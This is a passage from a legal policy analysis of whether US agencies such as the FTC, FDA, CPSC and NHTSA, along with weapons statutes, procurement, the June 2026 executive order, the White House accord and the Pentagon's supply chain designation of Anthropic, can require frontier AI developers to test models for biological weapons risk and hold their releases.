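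The same law can apply to a developer's safety promises. Several frontier developers publish frameworks that describe the tests they run before a release and what they will do if a model fails. If a developer promised to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, then released one without that test, it would have made a false statement to the public. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* makes this argument about the pledges that companies gave the Biden White House in 2023. The FTC had no power to demand the pledges, but it could sue a company that broke one.

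Whether the FTC can treat a broken safety pledge as deceptive depends heavily on the pledge's wording. The 2023 pledges gave companies latitude through words such as "developing" and "prioritizing". In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, the companies wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* calls such words unfalsifiable and finds a firm "will" only in the promise to meet regularly. Zweifel-Keegan is more hopeful and expects the FTC to watch whether companies keep to the accord. However, the agency would probably struggle to identify a false statement unless a company also announced that it had put the controls in place.

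A developer could also argue that its framework is not material because hardly any customers read it. The FTC could reasonably respond that it has enforced privacy policies that hardly anyone read, and that it normally presumes express claims are material. Its case would be stronger if business customers chose the model partly for its safety record. The larger weakness of relying on deception is that the developer decides how much to promise. A developer that publishes nothing, or openly withdraws a promise before its next release, has deceived nobody, so strict enforcement may lead cautious lawyers to recommend vaguer frameworks.

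In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would extend its deception authority to AI companies that secretly train models to distort their answers. The agency argues that this deceives users because AI companies have led the public to expect the most accurate answers their systems can give. According to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), honest errors would not count as deception, and companies could still limit answers to prevent cyberattacks. The proposal also suggests that some state AI laws conflict with the act. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) calls the deception theory fairly aggressive. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major AI companies say about their products and concluded that the FTC may have no viable case.

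The proposal could also affect safety measures. A developer that quietly makes its model worse at answering questions about pathogens is steering the answers without telling users. Openly refusing such questions would carry less legal risk, as would giving users a prominent notice. Holland & Knight reports that the FTC would not accept a disclosure buried in the terms of service. Public comments closed on July 31, and PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reported that the agency had not said when it would finish.

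### Why the FTC rarely writes rules

A rule would solve some of these problems because it would cover every developer at once, give clear notice, and let the FTC seek penalties for a first violation. But Congress made rules on unfair or deceptive practices hard to issue. Under section 18 of the act, which Congress added through the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 and tightened in 1980, the FTC must publish an advance notice before it proposes a rule. After the proposal, it must offer an informal hearing at which interested parties can cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. It must issue the final rule with findings on how common the practice is and on the rule's economic effects, and a court can strike the rule down if the evidence is insufficient.

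The FTC's most recent attempt at broad technology rules shows how long rulemaking takes. In August 2022 the agency published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on commercial surveillance and data security, in which it also asked about automated decisions. It had not proposed a rule when the administration changed in January 2025.

Before the FTC can propose a rule imposing the sample duty, it must also have reason to believe that the practice the rule targets is "prevalent". Only a few companies train frontier models, and most of the leading ones already test for biological risks, so the agency might struggle to show that skipping the tests is widespread. The act contains an older power to make "rules and regulations", which the FTC has used for competition rules, but Congress made section 18 the route for rules on unfair or deceptive practices. Merrill argues that the older power does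 not authorize binding rules even on competition.

### The power to demand answers

The FTC has stronger authority to demand information than to impose safety duties. Section 6(b) lets it order companies to file "annual or special" reports and answer specific questions in writing, even if it does not suspect anyone of breaking the law. The *Morton Salt* decision concerned this power. Because the section covers "annual" reports, it is less open to the objection raised against continuing reports under the Defense Production Act. In the 1970s the FTC required yearly financial reports from several hundred large manufacturers, and a federal appeals court upheld the program.

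The FTC has already used section 6(b) on AI developers. In a 2024 study, it examined the partnerships that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had formed with OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about companion chatbots, including how the companies test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers. Similar orders could require frontier developers to submit the results of their biological weapons tests, which would cover most of the reporting part of the sample duty. They would probably not compel a company to run a test it had never run. The FTC also tends to keep its studies small because it needs clearance from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more companies.

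The FTC investigates suspected violations with civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. It sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also planned to make executives testify. The investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* (The Indian Express). *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) noted that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

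If the Federal Trade Commission finds a violation, its past practice suggests a settlement requiring specified safeguards and outside reviews for 20 years. OpenAI and Anthropic already let the government test their models before release, so testing terms might change little for them. A competitor that did no testing and made no promises would not have to sign such a settlement.

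## Product, device and hazardous-material statutes applied to general-purpose models

The FTC can sue almost any company, but it has to derive each safety duty from a general ban on unfairness and deception. Other agencies enforce statutes that Congress wrote specifically for safety, which let them set standards, review products before sale or order recalls. Each of these statutes covers one class of things, such as consumer products, medical devices, vehicles, weapons or pathogens, and applies to a general-purpose model only if the model belongs to that class. Even then, the duty may fall on the company that builds the model into a product rather than on the developer.

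### Consumer products

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which sets safety standards, bans hazardous products and oversees recalls. The U.S. Code defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" that a company produces or distributes for consumers to buy or use at home, at school, in recreation "or otherwise". The definition does not mention software.

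In ordinary speech, an "article" is usually a physical thing, and a chat service on a remote server does not look like one. But the definition also covers things meant for a consumer's "personal use, consumption or enjoyment", which describes a chatbot app well, and the act's list of exclusions does not include software. Companies rarely challenge the agency's jurisdiction, and only a few court decisions discuss the term, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Desk Reference Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act*.

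The act applies more easily to software inside a physical product. A talking toy is plainly an article, and a model stored in its memory is arguably a component part. If the toy sends the child's words to a model on a server, the model's developer seems to have supplied a service. The toy company is a manufacturer in either case, because the act defines a manufacturer as anyone who produces, assembles or imports a consumer product.

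The agency also limits the kinds of harm it will consider. In *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair*, Acting Chairman Feldman (2026) said the CPSC can act on physical injuries from toys that contain AI, and he reminded toy makers of their duty to report hazards under section 15(b) of the act. But he said the agency is not "a content regulator" and has no authority over psychological harm, or over physical harm that a product's physical characteristics or operation did not cause. He had taken a similar position three days earlier in a letter to three senators, according to Mondaq's *Maryland's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act*. In another letter, posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, a senator urges the agency to protect children from AI products and cites children who died after conversations with chatbots.

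Under Feldman's reading, the agency can act on an overheating battery in a talking bear but probably not on a bear that persuades a child to climb out of a window. A parent could argue that talking is how the bear operates. The statute defines "risk of injury" as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, without requiring a physical cause, so a later Commission could read its power more broadly. It would still have trouble treating a pathogen that a criminal made with a chatbot's help as a hazard of the chatbot.

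### Medical devices and intended use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has stronger tools because many medical devices need its clearance or approval before sale. For those products, it can already require tests and hold back a release. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article, including a component, that is "intended for use in the diagnosis" of disease or in its cure, treatment or prevention. This definition is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, whose developer offers it for almost any use and may never single out medicine.

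A disclaimer does not settle a product's intended use. Under the rule in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, the FDA looks for objective intent, which it can infer from a company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of distribution, including the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose it never advertised. The FDA cannot infer intent from that knowledge alone when it has already authorized or exempted the device and health care providers are using it in a new way. This exception does not cover an unauthorized chatbot that patients consult directly.

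In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January, explains the exclusion for software that supports medical decisions. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
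- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

A chatbot for the public fails the third condition. Under the guidance, software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. But guidance does not bind companies, and the FDA's policy is not to enforce its requirements against some low-risk software. MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* reports that Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said companies could offer software that is "simply providing information" without FDA regulation.

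OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health the same week. The service can connect to a user's medical records and analyze test results, but OpenAI did not intend it to make formal diagnoses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026). The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), written by two students, argues that the service is a medical device anyway. The article points out that OpenAI knows users routinely ask health questions, and it treats the lack of safeguards against diagnosis as a design choice that reveals intent.

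The FDA's rule gives good support to the point about OpenAI's knowledge. The point about safeguards is too broad, because it would make any chatbot that discusses a cough a device. ChatGPT Health is a better candidate for device regulation than the underlying model, because OpenAI built the service to work with medical records. Even if the FDA agreed, it would be regulating a medical function, and whether a model reads a blood test correctly has little to do with its knowledge of pathogens.

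The FDA distinguishes the device from the model. Its August 2026 discussion paper, presented on the agency's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asks for comments on how to review such products. The agency would evaluate the product as users will encounter it, "and not the foundation model standing alone", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

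Companies have begun to bring such products to the FDA. According to McGuireWoods, UpDoc received an FDA clearance letter in December 2025 for what it calls the first cleared software that uses language models to talk to patients. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* states that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device, possibly because UpDoc did not announce its clearance until June 2026. UpDoc holds the clearance as the device's maker, regardless of who trained the models.

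### Motor vehicles

Software fits more easily under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses to regulate cars. The act's term "motor vehicle equipment" includes any system, part or component of a vehicle and accessories added later, and NHTSA took the position in 2016 that software can qualify. That year it ordered Comma.ai, a startup that planned to sell a driver-assistance kit for ordinary cars, to provide safety information. The founder cancelled the kit within days, so no court tested the agency's authority.

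Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve cars before sale. If manufacturers find a safety defect, they must notify the agency and the owners and repair it free of charge. For parts installed at the factory, the act treats the carmaker as the manufacturer, so these duties normally fall on the carmaker rather than the supplier. But under NHTSA's rules, a supplier must also report a defect in a part that more than one carmaker installed. A developer that sold the same driving model to several carmakers might therefore owe NHTSA a report directly.

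The agency also requires companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving or certain driver-assistance features to report crashes, under a standing order it issued in 2021 and amended in 2025. The order resembles the reporting part of the sample duty, but a crash triggers it, so it produces no information about models that are not used in vehicles.

### One model in three products

Suppose a developer sells access to one general-purpose model. A software company uses it in an app that recommends treatments to patients, a toy company puts it in a talking bear, and a carmaker uses it for a dashboard voice assistant. The developer then updates the model, and it starts to give wrong drug doses.

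| Product | Company with the main duty | What it owes | When the developer might owe something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient app | App company | To the FDA: evidence that the device is safe and effective, and control of later changes | It promotes the model for medical use itself |
| Talking bear | Toy company | To the CPSC: compliance with the toy standard and reports of physical hazards | The model is stored in the toy and counts as a component part |
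| Voice assistant | Carmaker | To NHTSA and owners: notice and free repair of safety defects | It supplies the same defective equipment to several carmakers |

The app company is responsible to the FDA for the wrong dose because it chose a medical use, even though it did not make the update. If the bear states the same wrong dose, the error may fall outside every safety agency's authority. A child could be physically hurt, but Feldman's reading leaves out harm caused by words, and the toy company never intended the bear for medicine.

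That changes if the toy company advertises that the bear can tell an ear infection from a cold. Under the FDA's rule, a seller that intends a product for a new use must label it for that use, so the toy company has that duty even if the developer sold the model for general conversation. The bear would then probably be a device, and the Consumer Product Safety Act excludes devices.

A car's voice assistant might be a vehicle safety defect if it distracted the driver or changed the car's speed, but not merely because it gave bad medical advice.

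These statutes do not reach a developer that sells a general tool, makes no claim about medicine, toys or driving, and lets its customers decide how to use it. The developer may face a state product liability suit or an FTC unfairness case, but none of the three agencies that regulate those fields could readily order it to withdraw the update from all its customers. The sample duty has the same problem, because a model could help someone make a biological weapon before any company has put it in an app, a toy or a car.

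### Laws on dangerous knowledge and materials

Federal laws on weapons and pathogens are closer to the subject of the sample duty. In 2024, the Institute for Law & AI examined how officials might stretch these laws to cover AI models. It estimated how likely the government was to use each law for oversight, but declined to estimate the chances of success in court.

The Atomic Energy Act prohibits the disclosure of Restricted Data, which includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. A capable model might produce such data by drawing inferences from public information, even if nobody designed it to do so. The Department of Energy already runs a permit system for access to Restricted Data. On the institute's theory, the department could declare by regulation that models failing certain safety criteria are likely to produce the data, and therefore require permits for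 them. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop conduct that the department believes will violate the act.

The institute rates this use "somewhat unlikely". The ban on communicating such information applies only where there is reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation, which is hard to show about a model before its release. The ban could also conflict with freedom of speech. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the act's limits. A permit rule would in any case cover only nuclear weapons.

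The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 makes it a crime to knowingly develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to "knowingly assist" a foreign state or any organization in doing so. The government can also sue to stop such conduct before it causes harm. Officials could argue that a developer knowingly assists weapon makers when it releases a model that would be useful to them.

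The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 gives the government somewhat broader authority. It prohibits assisting "any person", which would include a lone attacker, whereas the assistance clause in the biological act covers only assistance to states and organizations. It also lets the government sue over "preparation" for a violation.

The institute thinks the government is "unlikely" to use either act for AI oversight. Most past cases were prosecutions for possessing agents or weapons, and the institute found no precedent for a suit to block a technology that also has lawful uses. The main obstacle is the word "knowingly". As with the export rules on weapons, a developer whose model fails a test still does not know which user, if any, is building a weapon. A failed test would still strengthen the government's case, which gives developers another reason not to test. A suit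 might support the hold in an extreme case, but neither act requires a developer to run the test or report the result.

Under another law, passed in 2002 after the anthrax letter attacks, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture use the Federal Select Agent Program to regulate who may possess, use and transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The health department must also set "safeguard and security measures to prevent access" to them for terrorism or other crimes. Some scholars think this language would let the department require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. On an even broader reading, the department could regulate an AI model that helps criminals make the pathogens.

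The institute also rates this "unlikely." The provision's heading refers only to transfers of listed agents, the department seems to read its power narrowly, and courts would probably reject a licensing scheme for models based on this provision alone. A model contains only information about a listed virus, not the virus itself, which a laboratory needs permission to hold. The institute thinks the department might be capable of overseeing specialized models for drug discovery or gene editing, but not frontier models in general.

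### Pressure through the companies that agencies regulate

These statutes attach duties to uses and materials, so they cover the developer of a general-purpose model only in limited cases, such as when it sells a medical product itself. Agencies can still put pressure on developers through the companies they do regulate. For example, if a device maker needs information about the model inside its product to get FDA clearance, it has to obtain that information from the developer.

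In its August paper, the FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to models they buy from others, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods. A device maker could, for example, insist on advance notice of each update and refuse to buy from a developer that would not give it.

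The agency also suggested voluntary master files. A developer would submit confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to it in their own applications. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares the developer to the maker of a gel capsule, who may not want to show its recipe to the drug companies that buy the capsules. According to Covington, the device maker would still have to evaluate the finished device itself.

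How well this works depends on how much the developer wants the business. A small device maker has little bargaining power against a developer with hundreds of millions of users. The FDA has more, because if it refused to clear any device without the information, every device maker would be affected at once and an uncooperative developer could lose the medical market. But a device maker that downloads a model with published weights may have no supplier willing to answer questions.

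The legal basis is also unsettled, and the FDA stated that its paper does not address whether its existing powers are sufficient. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) argues that the FDA's suggestions for review before sale fit existing processes, but that those for monitoring afterwards may require new authority. Comments closed on October 19, 2026, and any binding requirement may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed years later.

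The CPSC could apply similar pressure through the toy standard, which industry helps write and which becomes mandatory when updated. On Feldman's reading, the standard could deal only with physical injury.

Even a cooperative developer would supply only information relevant to a particular product. An agency that wanted a model tested for biological weapons risks this way would have to explain how the test related to the safety of a patient app or a toy. The developer could also sell a carefully monitored version of its model to device makers and release a different one to the public on the same day.

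## Voluntary commitments backed by government leverage

None of the statutes examined so far clearly lets an agency order the developer of a general-purpose model to run a test or hold a release. In 2026 the Trump administration obtained something close to both by asking. An agency can make a request without statutory authority, and a company that agrees has no order to challenge in court. But if the company agrees only because it expects punishment for refusing, the government gets the effect of an order without having to show that Congress authorized it.

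### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. The order cites his authority under the Constitution and laws in general terms and names no statute that would let him bind a developer. It gives agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models".

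Within the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether a model in development was covered, then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. An earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days, but industry representatives argued that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

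The order covers little of the sample duty because its test measures only hacking ability and does not mention biology. It also leaves open what the government may do if a model performs badly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to further gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

Under a disclaimer in Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only what agencies may do under that section, and the order's general provisions preserve the powers they already hold under other laws. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models ten days after the order, it acted against the spirit of the disclaimer but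 did not breach its wording.

### A delayed release, a secret framework and an accord

On June 26, OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a general release but paused at the White House's request, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the company did not think such a process should "become the long-term default" but considered it the best way to get the models to more people. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

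The agencies finished the voluntary framework by early August. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials briefed a handful of companies and said they would not publish it. It added that firms outside the briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew little about. Neither the government nor a developer has to disclose the results of a review, or even that one took place (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Altman did disclose that OpenAI had submitted its later Astra model, and called the review "productive".

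The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's cyber office had nevertheless refused to hand over key documents. Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists what outsiders still cannot tell, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may share its model with foreign governments.

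The secrecy may limit the government's ability to use the framework against developers. Under the same act, an agency generally cannot use a rule or general policy against someone if it should have published the text in the Federal Register and did not, unless that person had actual notice of the terms. The framework may not be the kind of document that agencies must publish. If it is, the government probably could not use it against a developer it never briefed.

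On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title uses the administration's new name for AI in general. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities during training and deployment, including in biosecurity
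- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls the accord voluntary. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

On December 3 the White House added deadlines. As Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards. There is no penalty for missing a deadline, though the Federal Trade Commission could sue a company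 that falsely announced it had complied.

### Licensing or cooperation

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), also by Conner, is the main argument that these steps amount to licensing. Conner writes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but that together they let the President set the standards for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it, without explicit authority from Congress. Conner fears that a President could give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or approve the product of a company in which his family has invested.

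The complaint also comes from outside the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, describes the June order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used similar language in comments to Semafor.

The Administrative Procedure Act offers some support for the view that the GPT-5.6 process was licensing. It defines a license to include an agency's approval "or other form of permission", so clearance for a model might count even if nobody calls it a license. If the process was licensing, OpenAI went through it without the act's timing and notice protections for licenses.

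Defenders of the process can point out that the June order expressly rejects licensing and that no rule penalizes a developer for declining. Limited releases were also an industry practice before the government asked for one. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic chose in April to give Mythos only to the government and a few dozen security vendors and technology companies. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

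The cooperation argument describes the accord and the government's testing agreements fairly well, since the companies gain reputation and expertise from them. But it describes the release of GPT-5.6 poorly, because OpenAI changed its plan when officials asked and released the model broadly only after they approved.

### When a request becomes coercion

The Supreme Court case *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) helps explain when official pressure counts as compulsion. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but a distributor stopped selling the listed books, and the Court held the scheme unconstitutional.

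In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulator of telling the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim go forward, holding that officials may criticize and persuade but may not threaten a company with government action to suppress someone's speech.

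A developer that tried to use these cases against a request like the one to OpenAI would have to show the following:

1. The officials had, or seemed to have, power over the company.
2. In context, the company could reasonably understand the request as a threat.
3. The company reacted to it as a threat.
4. The officials wanted to punish or suppress speech.

Commerce had shown its power two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview by imposing a license requirement that took effect immediately. Its authority over foreign users is legally doubtful, but that would not help the government much, because the Rhode Island commission had no enforcement power. The government could answer that the request to OpenAI came through White House offices, which do not issue export licenses. But a company might reasonably assume that those offices talk to Commerce.

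No published message threatened OpenAI. However, a senior White House official told Politico that the controls on Anthropic had been "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Any competitor could infer that refusing to cooperate risked similar controls. The evidence of a threat grew stronger in July, when the head of BIS mentioned using the "tools at our disposal" against developers that decline to show the government their models. That statement is more useful evidence for a developer that received a later request than for OpenAI.

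Altman's public disappointment suggests that OpenAI gave in to pressure, but his later praise of the Astra review suggests that the company had come to see the benefits of cooperating.

The hardest element to prove is the aim of suppressing speech. The Rhode Island commission objected to what books said, and the New York regulator allegedly objected to the NRA's advocacy. But officials were apparently worried about what hackers could do with GPT-5.6, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. The argument would be much stronger if the unpublished framework contained demands about a model's political answers, which Conner considers easy to imagine after Trump's executive order against "woke AI".

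A developer without a speech claim could still argue that the request was really an order that no statute authorized. But the Administrative Procedure Act generally lets a company challenge only final agency action, roughly a completed decision with legal consequences, and a request that a company may lawfully ignore usually does not qualify. The act also does not cover the President's own decisions. Customers who lost access would have a weak case too. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that social media users could not sue officials over the removal of their posts because they had not shown that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, caused it.

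The government can put quite strong pressure on a developer before a court will treat that pressure as a command, especially when the developer does not want to sue.

### Purchasing power

The government is on firmer legal ground when it uses its own spending as leverage, because a company has no general right to a federal contract. The "reasonably close nexus" test for purchasing policy under the Procurement Act is also loose. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington used this approach to uphold President Carter's requirement that contractors follow wage and price guidelines, reasoning that restraining prices would reduce what the government paid.

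The COVID-19 vaccine cases show where this power may end. In September 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to add a contract clause that in practice required contractors' employees to get vaccinated. He argued that healthier workers would miss fewer days. Three federal appeals courts kept the requirement on hold for the parties that had sued. The Fifth Circuit said the same reasoning would let a President require contractors' employees to lose weight. The Ninth Circuit upheld the requirement, but Biden revoked it in May 2023, and the court then withdrew its ruling because the dispute was over. The Supreme Court never decided the issue.

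These cases suggest that a contract clause is legally safest when it concerns the thing the government is buying. An agency that buys a model could require the developer to test whether that model helps people make biological weapons and to report the result. Requiring tests of the developer's other models would be harder to justify as efficient purchasing. A clause that barred the company from releasing a failed model to the public would closely resemble the vaccine requirement, since it would use a purchase to control what the company does elsewhere.

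The administration has used procurement to loosen the restrictions developers place on the use of their AI tools. In 2026 it proposed contract terms that would give agencies unrestricted use of the tools they buy, according to HSF Kramer.

Grants work similarly but matter less to frontier developers, which rely mainly on private investment and sales. An agency may attach only conditions that Congress has authorized. In 2018 the Seventh Circuit blocked the Attorney General from adding immigration conditions to a police grant because Congress had not given him that power, though the Second Circuit later disagreed. Conditions on speech must also stay within the funded program. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving HIV/AIDS funding adopt a policy opposing prostitution.

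Trump's June order told the White House budget office to look for grant money for AI that finds software vulnerabilities. The government could probably lawfully require safety tests on the funded work if the underlying grant program allowed it. Such grant conditions may be useful mainly with universities, which often depend on federal grants and which the Federal Trade Commission generally cannot sue.

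### The supply chain risk designation

The government can also exclude a company from its purchases. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act faded, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a defense system. Section 4713 of title 41, enacted by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

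Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth went further than either designation, ordering all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banning defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin described these steps in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and called the evidence offered for them "slim."

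On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic, holding that the section 3252 designation was invalid under the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements on AI policy, as HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the government's position, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology.

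Anthropic challenged the other designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, because the 2018 act requires challenges to go directly there (Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic noted in its motion that the Pentagon wanted the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months even while it barred other contractors from using it.

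On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic enforced its restrictions by training them into the model, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", according to the company's petition as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not mean to make contractors choose between accepting the Secretary's terms and being labeled a national security threat.

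The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because only section 3252 mentions an adversary, but they do disagree on retaliation. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) says the section 4713 designation remains in force and that defense contractors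 should treat it as an active requirement.

The ruling works against safety duties. If the reason for a restriction does not matter, a developer that trains its model to refuse questions about pathogens could also be a supply chain risk to a defense laboratory that wants answers. The statute is also poorly suited to requiring such restrictions, because a model that helps a terrorist grow a virus is working as built, and nobody has manipulated it to disrupt a government system.

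### The sample duty without a command

| Lever | Test for biological weapons risk | Report to an agency | Hold on release | If the developer declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order's framework | No, its benchmark covers hacking | The government can examine the model itself | Up to 30 days of early access, with no stated consequence for a bad result | No penalty in the order, but Commerce may turn to export controls |
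| White House accord | Yes, through the company's own controls | No, reports go to the board | None | No legal penalty |
| Contract terms | Yes, for the model sold | Yes | Probably only on delivery to the government | It loses the contract |
| Grant conditions | Yes, for funded work | Yes | Only for funded work | It loses the grant |
| Supply chain designation | No | No | No | The government excludes it from covered purchases |

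The voluntary testing agreements with the government's AI center fill some of these gaps, since the center evaluates biological risks, which the June framework apparently does not have to cover. As evidence of the danger, CBS News reports that Anthropic says it has stopped several apparent efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

The consequences of refusal depend on what the developer needs from the government. Anthropic says the Pentagon's blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Its dispute with the Commerce Department took Fable offline for 19 days. According to the Atlantic Council, that dispute ended with private promises to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity.

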